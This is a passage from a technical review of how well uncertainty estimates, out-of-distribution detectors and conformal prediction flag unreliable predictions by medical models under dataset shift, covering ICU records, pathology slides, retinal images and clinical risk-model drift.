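The autoencoder and the component analysis also missed most of the groups, though they did less badly on some, such as elective admissions. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that patients in these groups are mixed in with the others, even when many of the group averages differ. For instance, a group can have a higher average heart rate without any member having a heart rate unusual for intensive care.

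Emergency admissions are the clearest case of correlated failure. For most of the methods, the mortality AUROC fell to between 0.71 and 0.74, and detection was barely better than guessing. A threshold on uncertainty would therefore have referred about the same share of emergency patients as of familiar ones, even though predictions for the emergency patients were worse. The miss rate can't be calculated from this test, because it does not show whether the networks were wrong more often about the emergency patients with the most uncertain predictions.

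The test's design may explain part of the drop. Emergency admissions make up 87% of the MIMIC-III data, so withholding them left the networks with roughly 2,000 of some 14,800 training stays. In eICU, where emergency admissions are under 3% of the data, a network trained without them still reached about 0.82 on them. However, a shortage of training data does not justify the failure of the uncertainty estimates, because epistemic uncertainty should measure lack of knowledge.

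For newborns, by contrast, the networks predicted worse than guessing and their uncertainty rose, as it should have. However, a rule that rejected anyone under 18 would have caught the same patients without a network.

The third test used eICU as unfamiliar data for models trained on MIMIC-III, and MIMIC-III for models trained on eICU. A plot of the two databases shows almost no overlap, and the autoencoder and the component analysis were the best at telling them apart. Most of the networks did poorly. The anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop did well only when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, so Ulmer and colleagues attributed their success to quirks of the data and the weights.

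Yet most of the networks had a mortality AUROC of 0.87 on the other database, no lower than on the one they were trained on. The shift that their uncertainty estimates missed had not visibly worsened their ranking of patients by risk, and a hospital that referred every patient the autoencoder flagged would have referred many whose risk the network ranked well. AUROC does not measure calibration, which may still have worsened.

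### Why a corrupted value raises confidence

The result of the first test follows from how these networks are built. Most use the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up nearly any input far enough makes such a network give one answer a probability close to 1.

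The units inside the network divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, no unit switches between zero and positive, so the network only multiplies and adds, and its logits are a linear function of the input.

Now multiply a patient's record x by a growing factor α. The record moves outwards along a straight line. This line cannot leave a region and later return to it, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many regions to cross. Beyond some α the record therefore stays in one region for good. The logit of class k there is α v(k)·x + a(k), with fixed weights v(k) and a fixed offset a(k). If k is the class with the largest v(k)·x, its confidence is

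p(k) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α (v(j) − v(k))·x + a(j) − a(k)))

where the sum runs over the other classes j. Each (v(j) − v(k))·x is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1. The proof needs the classes to have different weights in that region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet.

Suppose a network's logit for death is 0.5x − 1, where x is a blood measurement. At x = 4, the logit is 1 and the predicted risk is 0.73. If someone misplaces the decimal point and enters 40, the logit is 19 and the risk is within a hundred-millionth of 1. The network applies the same formula at 40 even if the training data contain no value near it. Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger values. With a temperature of 5, the risk is 0.98 at x = 40 and again almost 1 at x = 400.

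Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the proof to changes in a single feature, the kind of corruption used in the first test. The extended proof requires that the feature affect every class's logit, and that it affect no two of them equally, in the region where the record ends up. They found that this condition usually held in a small synthetic example.

The scaling factor need not be enormous. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, and the median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across four datasets. The theorem does not strictly apply to valid images because pixels have a maximum value, but a laboratory value typed into a record has no limit unless the software imposes one. A simple range check would reject a heart rate of 800 regardless of the network's confidence, and the check's own failures would not depend on the network's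 weights.

### Why the members of an ensemble agree

We can add a second network to the example, with the logit 0.4x − 0.5. It gives a risk of 0.75 at x = 4 and almost 1 at x = 40. The two networks have different weights, but both slopes are positive, so both predicted risks of death approach 1 as x increases and the disagreement between them vanishes. Networks trained on the same patients will tend to share this positive slope if high values were dangerous for those patients.

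A third network with the logit −0.1x + 1.4 would also give 0.73 at x = 4, but only 0.07 at x = 40. The three networks would then average 0.69 at x = 40, and the ensemble would raise an alarm. As x grows further, the average approaches two thirds, because two of the outputs approach 1 and the third approaches 0.

Ulmer and Cinà proved more generally that, if every member meets similar conditions, the uncertainty of ensembles and dropout settles at a fixed level as a feature's value grows. This holds whether one measures uncertainty by the highest probability, the variance between members, the entropy, or the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement. The level can be high or low, depending on how much the members disagree, but the uncertainty eventually stops changing with distance.

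This probably explains the exceptions in the first test. The anchored ensemble is designed to keep its members different from one another, which slightly reduced its mortality AUROC on MIMIC-III, to 0.837 from the ordinary ensemble's 0.847. Bayes-by-Backprop's AUROC was only 0.63, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied because it failed to fit the data.

### Making confidence fall with distance

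As a remedy, Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise images as well as real ones, penalizing confidence on the noise and on the worst-case images close to it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on such worst-case noise fell from 1.00 to 0.11, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, average confidence was still 0.76. The theorem also still applied. Scaling up an input again produced 99.9% confidence, though the median factor required rose from 8 to 45.

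Another approach is to treat the weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights of a trained two-class network with a bell-shaped distribution around them. If the logit then has mean m and variance s², the predicted probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

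If the slope of 0.5 in the example has a standard deviation of 0.5, the logit's standard deviation is 0.5x, and the predicted risk is 0.65 at x = 4 and 0.82 at x = 40. The risk never exceeds 0.83, however large x becomes, because m and s grow at the same rate and their ratio levels off. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.98, which is too high to be much use in a monitor. A wider distribution lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on ordinary patients, in this case from 0.73 to 0.65. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a limit exists even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

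*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, removes the remaining confidence. It adds a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data, so s outgrows m and the prediction falls back to maximum uncertainty. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar guarantee without treating the weights as uncertain. It gives the network an extra class that outweighs the original ones far from the training data.

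Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call a model *distance-aware* if its uncertainty rises steadily with an input's distance from the training examples. This requires more than a particular limit at infinite distance. They argue that if nothing is known about inputs outside the training data, the safest prediction in the worst case gives every class the same probability, and that a model can move towards that prediction only if it takes the input's distance into account.

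The method makes two changes to an ordinary network. *Spectral normalisation* restricts the weights of the hidden layers so that inputs that are far apart stay apart in the network's representation. A *Gaussian process*, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples, replaces the usual output layer. In a two-dimensional example, the network remained confident in areas without data when only one of these changes was made. Without spectral normalisation, the hidden layers may give an unfamiliar patient the same representation as a familiar one, as satellite networks may do with cloud-covered land.

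### The later benchmark on medical tables

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 24 detectors, a newer release of eICU, and MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They also tested a transformer adapted to tabular data. The next table gives detection AUROCs for models trained on MIMIC-IV. "Distance" is a score based on how far a patient's representation lies from those of the training classes. For the last two columns, the researchers trained the models only on patients from the cardiac unit or only on those over 70.

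| Detector | eICU patients | Patients from other units | Patients aged 70 or under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, simple network | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Confidence, transformer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Distance, simple network | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Distance, transformer | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The simple network was far more confident about patients from the other database than about patients from the database it was trained on. The transformer was not, perhaps because its attention mechanism breaks the linearity the theorem depends on. The training data also mattered. When the simple network was trained on the many hospitals in eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV patients, the AUROC for its confidence was 0.51, which is about chance level but not inverted.

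The distance score separated the databases almost perfectly, even though it uses the same simple network as the confidence score in the first row. As in Shin and Kim's image networks, the representation held information that the confidence score did not capture. This qualifies the pessimistic conclusion that Ulmer and colleagues reached in 2020, when they had tested only measures computed from the networks' predicted probabilities.

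Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detection is nearly solved for data far from the training set but remains an open problem for data close to it. Every detector failed almost completely to identify younger patients. Their overlap with older patients may explain that failure, but overlap can't fully explain the poor results on subtle shifts, because the best detector on MIMIC-IV reached only 0.78 even when the researchers multiplied one feature by ten, which makes a record plainly different.

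The benchmark did not measure whether the mortality predictions were wrong, an omission that Jaeger and colleagues criticised in such tests. In the 2020 experiments, switching databases, which is the easier shift to detect, did not visibly worsen the predictions. The predictions did get worse for emergency admissions, which are among the subtle shifts that detectors still miss.

Distance-aware models had mixed results on these records. One in the benchmark, built on Liu and colleagues' method, detected eICU patients with an AUROC of 0.98 when trained on MIMIC-IV, but its AUROC was only 0.73 in the opposite direction, where the autoencoder reached 0.97. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, tested the same model on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. They trained detectors on patients' last day before discharge and tested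 them on earlier days, when patients were sicker. Every detector except the distance-aware one flagged patients more reliably the further they were from discharge. A guarantee about distance evidently helps little if the distance the network measures doesn't reflect what makes a patient different.

Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend detecting unfamiliar patients with a model of the records themselves rather than with a predictor's uncertainty. Their best-performing model was a *normalising flow*, which learns to transform the data into a simple bell curve and can then compute how probable any record is. It detected COVID-19 patients, who were absent from its training data, with an AUROC above 0.9. But they warn that such a model can flag patients as unfamiliar because their outcome is rare. If few patients in the training data died, it may flag dying patients, for whom the prediction matters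 most. In the 2023 benchmark, the flow perfectly separated MIMIC-IV patients from the eICU patients it was trained on, but it scored 0.32 on the test with other care units, well below guessing.

The theorem also suggests a simple repair for the confidence score. If a network's last layer is linear and its confidence approaches 1 as a feature grows, at least one number in the layer before it must grow without limit. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) therefore records how large these numbers get on familiar patients, measures how far a new patient exceeds that range, and adds the excess to the uncertainty score. For one type of network trained on eICU, the extra term raised confidence-based detection from 0.13 to 0.94 when a feature was multiplied by 1,000. At a factor of ten the gain was smaller,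 from 0.48 to 0.70, and for the transformer it was one or two points. The term stays near zero for unfamiliar patients who don't cause unusually large numbers inside the network, so it might well miss emergency admissions.

### Gene activity in tumours

Approximate Bayesian methods did better in a study that tested them on real new data with known answers. MacDonald, Foley and colleagues (2023), in *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics*, trained networks on 8,202 samples of 32 cancer types. The networks used a cancer's RNA, which shows how active each gene is, to identify where in the body it began. The new data came partly from other sources, consisted largely of tumours that had spread, and included some cancer types absent from training.

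They compared a plain network with three variants. The first used Monte Carlo dropout, the second added spectral normalisation, and the third was an ensemble of networks like the second. All four were about 97% accurate on familiar data and 80% to 82% accurate on new samples of known cancer types. But the ECE on those new samples was 16% for the plain network and 5% for the second and third variants.

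To test referral, MacDonald and colleagues chose uncertainty thresholds that gave 97.5% to 99% accuracy among accepted cases on familiar data. They then applied the same thresholds to all the new data, as a laboratory would if it had set its threshold during development. Accuracy among accepted cases fell by an average of 9.2 percentage points for the plain network and about half as much, 4.3 points, for dropout with spectral normalisation.

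The Bayesian variants made an old threshold safer, but they were barely better at identifying wrong answers. All four models scored between 93.3% and 93.7% on a measure that combines accuracy with how well uncertainty ranks the errors.

The models also failed to flag some of the unseen cancers. All 40 samples of acral melanoma, which grows on palms, soles and nail beds, were classified as ordinary skin melanoma, and all four models assigned them lower uncertainty than any other unseen type. MacDonald and colleagues regard this as biologically reasonable, since acral melanoma is a subtype of skin melanoma. Still, a doctor could not have told from the models' uncertainty that the subtype was missing from the training data.

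## Pathology slides and retinal photographs from other hospitals

Medical images contain traces of the hospital that made them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained a neural network to identify where each one came from. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai X-rays. The small metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped reveal the source, but most regions of an X-ray were enough without them.

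These traces help predict the diagnosis if disease is more common at one hospital. In these data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH films. Ranking the films by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on their combined test films but only 0.815 in Indiana. Zech and colleagues then drew new training samples that differed only in their pneumonia rates. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was about the same on the combined films (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the combined films and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

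Markings that reveal which hospital took an X-ray can make a network confidently wrong. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. Suppose a network has learned this difference and is given a film from a third hospital with markings like Mount Sinai's. If it would assign a pneumonia probability of 0.10 to the same lungs with NIH markings, it would assign 0.83 to this film, and a rule that refers cases with confidence below 0.8 would not refer it. Zech and colleagues did not test whether confidence identified the errors, but they found extreme miscalibration between hospitals. For a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH films, the slope relating predicted to actual pneumonia rates was 0.047 instead of the ideal 1, so even a large rise in predicted probability meant hardly any more pneumonia.

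### Lymphoma slides from other laboratories

Pathology slides have similar traces, because every laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition that can look very similar. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the predictions under Monte Carlo dropout. On familiar slides, after they removed the most uncertain tenth, the network found every lymphoma, with about 2% false alarms.

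For a harder test, they trained networks only on slides from their own centre. The AUROC was 1.0 on other slides from that centre and between 0.63 and 0.69 on slides from outside. A variance threshold that rejected at most 10% of predictions on the internal slides rejected more than half of those on the outside slides. Staff would notice such a rise in referrals, so they could tell from the uncertainty estimates that something had changed.

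The network's uncertainty estimates did not help identify which diagnoses were wrong. Syrykh and colleagues report accuracy between 63% and 69% on slides from other hospitals, and it was no higher on the slides the network was most certain about. If the accepted half contains errors at the same rate as the rejected half, the miss rate, or share of wrong diagnoses that are accepted, is about 0.5, and choosing which slides to reject by coin toss would work as well. A laboratory that followed the usual rule, with a pathologist reading only the rejected slides, would have accepted a wrong diagnosis for about a third of the rest. It could have avoided this harm if it had stopped using the network when referrals rose fivefold.

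### A new hospital and a new kind of cancer

Two studies of breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes suggest that moving to a new hospital does not always do this much damage. *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?* (Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on small patches of slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from the same hospitals, from a new hospital, and from patients with colon cancer. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) trained models on slides from two Dutch centres and tested them on slides from Sweden. Within the Swedish slides, it also compared ductal breast cancer, which makes up about 70% of cases, with lobular, which makes up about 10%.

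The table gives the share of patches that a single network misclassified and the AUROC with which uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Study | Test slides | Error rate | Error detection, one network | Error detection, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thagaard and colleagues | Familiar hospitals | 9.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | New hospital | 5.7% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| | Colon cancer | 21.0% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
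| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues | Dutch | 8.6% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| | Swedish, all | 8.2% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| | Swedish, ductal | 6.1% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | Swedish, lobular | 17.7% | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A new hospital did not raise the error rate in either study, and it lowered error detection by 0.05 at most. Changing the type of cancer did more harm. The network made almost three times as many errors on the lobular set as on the ductal set, and its uncertainty estimates were much worse at detecting them, which is correlated failure. Both sets contain the same 3,480 healthy patches, so the extra errors must be missed tumours, about 800 among the 3,480 lobular patches. The network probably classified many of these as healthy with high confidence. Lobular cancer grows in less obvious patterns that pathologists also find harder to see, so they might miss the tumour even in a referred case.

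The abstract of the Swedish study reports that 70% to 90% of errors were detected. That range appears to come from the AUROCs, which do not measure the share of errors detected. Neither study set a referral threshold on familiar slides and then applied it to new ones.

More elaborate measures of uncertainty lost more of their value on the Swedish slides. Disagreement within an ensemble detected errors on the Dutch slides with an AUROC of 0.83, the best result there, but its AUROC on the Swedish slides was 0.77, slightly below the 0.78 of one network's plain confidence. Dropout had detected errors at least as well as plain confidence in the earlier study, but Pocevičiūtė and colleagues copied that study's dropout settings and got an AUROC of only about 0.6.

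In Thagaard and colleagues' study, the ECE of a single network was 4.9% on familiar hospitals, 2.1% on the new hospital and 11.8% on colon cancer. An ensemble reduced all three, with the colon cancer figure falling to 7.5%. They also tested whether uncertainty would flag squamous cell carcinoma, a type of cancer absent from training. The ensemble's detection AUROC was 0.73, and a threshold that flagged 95% of the new cancer's patches would also have flagged 93% of the familiar ones. *Mixup*, which trains a network on blends of two images, reached 0.86. The networks still distinguished tumour from healthy tissue with about 89% accuracy, which made the failure less serious than it might have been. Thagaard and colleagues nevertheless warn against expecting current methods to flag new abnormalities.

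### A threshold that carried over

The best evidence for a fixed threshold comes from a lung cancer study, *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 941 slides to distinguish the two main types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They divided each slide into tiles and measured each tile's uncertainty as the standard deviation of 30 predictions made with dropout. They discarded tiles above one uncertainty threshold and used the average uncertainty of the rest to decide whether the slide counted as high-confidence.

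They chose both thresholds using only training data. They point out that earlier studies had picked thresholds using the uncertainty of the test data, which a hospital cannot do before it starts using a network. On 416 patients from a collection assembled by several institutions, accuracy was 85.3% for an ordinary network and 97.5% for the patients accepted under the thresholds. On 190 slides from the Mayo Clinic, the corresponding figures were 94.1% and 100%.

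The thresholds even helped with cancers of other organs. The ordinary network recognised 76.3% of adenocarcinomas from organs such as the breast, colon and prostate. The thresholds accepted 59.4% of these slides, and the network classified 95.2% of those correctly. Dolezal and colleagues also tested the network on 4,015 slides of tumours that belonged to neither type, so any diagnosis was wrong. The thresholds rejected 78.5% of these slides, but the other 862 still received a confident diagnosis.

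Both this study and the lymphoma study used dropout, so the method alone can't explain why certainty tracked accuracy in only one of them. The training data are a more likely reason. Dolezal and colleagues trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tissue from many hospitals, and standardised the colours of the stains, while the lymphoma networks that failed were trained on slides from a single centre. A network trained on many stains is less likely to treat a new one as evidence for a diagnosis. Syrykh and colleagues report that training on slides from several centres solved their problem.

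Ensembles may add some protection, as Roschewitz and colleagues found for calibration. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) describes a test in which networks trained on one collection of lymph-node slides diagnosed whole slides from another. An ensemble's uncertainty still separated right from wrong diagnoses, but a single model's uncertainty was not always enough to do so.

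### Sets of diagnoses with a guarantee

Unlike these thresholds, *split conformal prediction* comes with a guarantee about the error rate. It returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer. The user chooses how often the set may leave out the true diagnosis, and the method sets its threshold accordingly.

Suppose a network grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, and a clinic tolerates an error rate α of 0.1. It first sets aside n labelled photographs that the network did not learn from. For each one it calculates a score s that is high when the true grade looks implausible to the network. The simplest score is one minus the probability of that grade. The threshold is

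q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 photographs, q is the 90th smallest score. For a new photograph x, the method then returns every grade whose score is no higher than q:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

If q is 0.7, the set contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.3. A photograph with a probability of 0.9 for "no disease" gets that grade alone, while one with 0.45 for "moderate" and 0.35 for "severe" gets both.

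The guarantee follows from how the new photograph's score, calculated for its true grade, ranks among the 99 others. If nothing distinguishes the new photograph from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q, in which case the set contains the true grade. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's quality, but a bad network needs larger sets.

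It does assume *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the old and new cases must be equally probable. Shuffled photographs from the same clinic and period satisfy this, but a batch from another clinic generally does not. The 90% guarantee also applies only to the average over all patients, so the rate can be lower for a particular grade or group.

The share of sets that contain the true answer is the method's *coverage*, a different quantity from coverage in selective prediction.

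### From one eye clinic to another

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, tested how coverage changes when the clinic changes. They trained networks on APTOS, a collection from an Indian eye hospital, and used 366 of its photographs to set the thresholds for the prediction sets. They then tested the sets on other APTOS photographs and on IDRiD, 455 photographs from an Indian clinic with a different camera and sicker patients. Severe disease, the fourth of five grades, made up about 5% of the training photographs and 18% of IDRiD.

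The table shows their results for one network, EfficientNet-B0, with a coverage target of 0.90 and four scoring methods. The cumulative score adds the probabilities of the grades from the most probable down to the candidate, and a variant penalises large sets. The adjacent score adds only neighbouring grades, so a set can't contain "mild" and "severe" without "moderate".

| Score | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Coverage of severe cases, IDRiD | Grades per set, APTOS and IDRiD |
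|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.905 | 0.657 | 0.302 | 1.20, 1.39 |
| Cumulative | 0.928 | 0.710 | 0.431 | 1.36, 1.65 |
| Cumulative with penalty | 0.917 | 0.669 | 0.333 | 1.27, 1.48 |
| Adjacent | 0.940 | 0.766 | 0.710 | 1.51, 1.87 |

With the simple score, the share of sets that left out the true grade rose from under 10% to 34%. The sets grew, as they should when a network is less sure, but only by about a sixth. Severe disease accounts for more than a third of the misses, but the sets also left out the true grade in about 26% of the other cases, so the larger share of severe cases cannot explain the whole failure.

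The adjacent score helped most with severe disease because "severe" lies between two other grades, so a set that grows outwards from a nearby wrong answer tends to include it. This reason is unrelated to the new camera. The adjacent score had slightly lower coverage than the cumulative one for the most advanced grade, which is at the end of the scale. A larger network, ResNet-50, kept more of its coverage, between 0.684 and 0.858 depending on the score.

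Calibration error did not reveal the loss of coverage when Hasan and colleagues tested a vision transformer on a third collection, Messidor-2. The model's ECE was 0.137, slightly better than the 0.150 on APTOS, yet coverage with the cumulative score fell from 0.920 to 0.632. The two measures can diverge because the ECE uses only the probability of the network's top answer, while coverage depends on the probability of the true grade, which can be close to zero when the top answer is wrong.

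*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case from medical records. When several models for chronic kidney disease were tested on another hospital's patients, their prediction sets had a coverage of 0.22 to 0.25 against a target of 0.90. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of the patients, so their sets looked certain even though about three quarters of them were wrong. The paper recommends tracking coverage as a signal of shift. That is sensible, but hospitals can't calculate coverage until they know the true diagnoses, and the size of the sets would not have warned them of the problem.

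### Prostate biopsies, and what a single answer is worth

Conformal prediction handled unfamiliar tissue better than an unfamiliar scanner. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied it to a system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, with a tolerated error rate of 0.1%. They set separate thresholds for benign and cancerous tissue so that the error-rate guarantee would apply to each class. On 794 biopsies from the laboratory and scanners used in training, the system alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction it made one error, and for 22% of the biopsies it returned both labels, meaning that a pathologist should decide.

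They then tested the system on 179 biopsies with rare forms of cancer or benign tissue that resembles cancer. The system alone misclassified 44. Conformal prediction reduced the errors to 3 but sent 80% of the biopsies to a pathologist. Because the tolerated error rate was so small, even slight uncertainty was enough to put both labels in the prediction set, and the system was evidently uncertain about this tissue.

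To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues used 449 slides that the laboratory had scanned on two machines. When they trained on one machine's images and tested on the other's, the error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every level they tried. The same happened with slides from two outside laboratories. A statistical comparison with the calibration slides could detect the new scanner from 49 slides and the outside laboratories from 10 and 12. As with the lymphoma slides, it was easier to detect the shift in a batch than to find individual errors.

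A conformal method's single-label predictions can also be less reliable than they look. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, object to studies that keep only these predictions and treat them as safe. Suppose there are two classes and a 90% target. The method meets the target if 80% of patients get the right label alone, 10% get both labels and 10% get the wrong label alone. It also meets the target if 90% get both labels and 10% get the wrong label alone, in which case all the single-label predictions are wrong. In practice, single-label predictions tend to be more accurate than the rest, but Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence, which the conformal method merely reuses.

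Their experiments confirm the other limits. On photographs of skin lesions, coverage met its target overall but fell short for melanoma. Prediction sets for common moles contained the right label more often than required, which raised the average. On lymph-node slides, coverage met its target for the three centres in the training data but missed it for two new ones. It also missed the target when they kept the same centres but changed the proportion of tumour patches.

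### Weighting the old cases to match the new ones

If the new clinic's photographs differ in known ways from the old ones, the calibration cases can count unequally. This is the idea of *weighted conformal prediction*, introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common such an image is in the new data than in the old. The threshold is then the point below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases.

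Suppose 80% of the old clinic's photographs are sharp and 20% are blurred, and that a threshold of 0.7 gives a coverage of 0.95 on sharp ones and 0.70 on blurred ones. The average is 0.90, as intended. At a new clinic where 80% of photographs are blurred, the same threshold gives only 0.75. The method therefore weights sharp photographs by 0.25 and blurred ones by 4, so that the threshold is chosen for a mostly blurred set. If a threshold of 0.85 covers 98% of the sharp photographs and 88% of the blurred ones, coverage at the new clinic returns to 0.90. The prediction sets are larger, but the clinic does not have to label any new photographs.

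This repair needs accurate weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the ratio must be known exactly or approximated well, even though the distributions it compares have many dimensions. The 2019 paper showed that weights estimated from unlabelled data can work, but its example was low-dimensional, whereas a colour photograph of the size Hasan and colleagues used consists of over 400,000 numbers.

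A new scanner can break the method. *JAWS* (2022) notes that the guarantee requires every kind of input in the new data to have been possible in the old. If the scanner produces colours that never occurred before, p_old is zero for its images and the ratio is undefined. In practice, the ratio can be estimated with a classifier that tells old images from new, as Zech and colleagues' network did almost perfectly. Suppose the classifier gives every old photograph a probability of 0.001 of being new and every new one 0.999. The weights are then about 0.001 and 999. The new photograph also counts in the total, with an infinitely high score because its true grade is unknown, and all 366 calibration photographs together weigh only 0.37. No finite threshold reaches 90% of the total, so the set must contain all five grades. It is certain to include the true grade but does nothing to identify it. A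 less accurate classifier would give milder weights and smaller sets, but those sets would no longer have the guarantee.

A new grading standard breaks the method less visibly, because it is a concept shift and the weights depend only on the images. If the second clinic's doctors call some photographs "severe" that the first clinic's would have called "moderate", the images may be identical and all the weights equal to 1, so the sets stay the same and miss the new grades. Such differences occur in Zech and colleagues' data, where a Mount Sinai film was labelled positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than for the other two sources.

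Under label shift, the weights should be computed from grades instead of images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes the methods for covariate shift and label shift to separate papers, and a clinic would have to know which shift it faces to choose between them. APTOS and IDRiD differ in both their cameras and their share of severe disease, so neither method's assumptions hold.

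Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, describe another method that needs no new labels. They recalibrate on the new images, treating the network's own answers as correct and mixing in random labels where the network is uncertain. On small photographs and handwritten digits, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. Because the calibration treats confident mistakes as correct, the method is weakest against the errors that a monitor most needs to catch.

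Labels from the new hospital avoid this problem because they do not come from the network. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage at the two new centres by recalibrating on 1,000 labelled patches from those centres. Fewer may be enough, since by the usual formula for the spread of coverage, 100 independent cases typically bring it within about 3 percentage points of a 90% target, and 1,000 within about 1 point. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of patches from separate patients. For a rare grade, collecting even 100 cases could take years, and the scanner or the patients may change again in the meantime.

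## Clinical risk models whose calibration drifts over the years

A hospital's data change over the years even if it keeps the same model and equipment, because patients grow older, treatments improve and doctors record things differently. Most studies of this slow shift look at models that predict a patient's risk of some event. Doctors act on the predicted risk itself, for instance by ordering a biopsy when it is above 10%, so a wrong prediction can do harm even if the model still ranks patients correctly.

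In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict whether a patient would suddenly lose kidney function in hospital. They used data from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. Some models were regressions, which add up weighted measurements. Others used machine learning, including a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The researchers then tested the models, unchanged, on admissions from each later year through 2012.

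All seven models kept ranking patients about as well as before. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that their AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75. But the models began to overpredict risk. Over the same years, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and Davis and colleagues found a strong link between this fall and the overprediction. A model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% at the end of the period would have predicted about five injuries for every four that occurred.

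The random forest and the neural network drifted least. Their overprediction stayed small and stable, while the regressions' overprediction grew. The methods diverged as the associations between patients' measurements and kidney injury changed. But machine learning may not be the only way to limit drift. In a thesis on the same hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also modelled death within 30 days of admission. For that outcome, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

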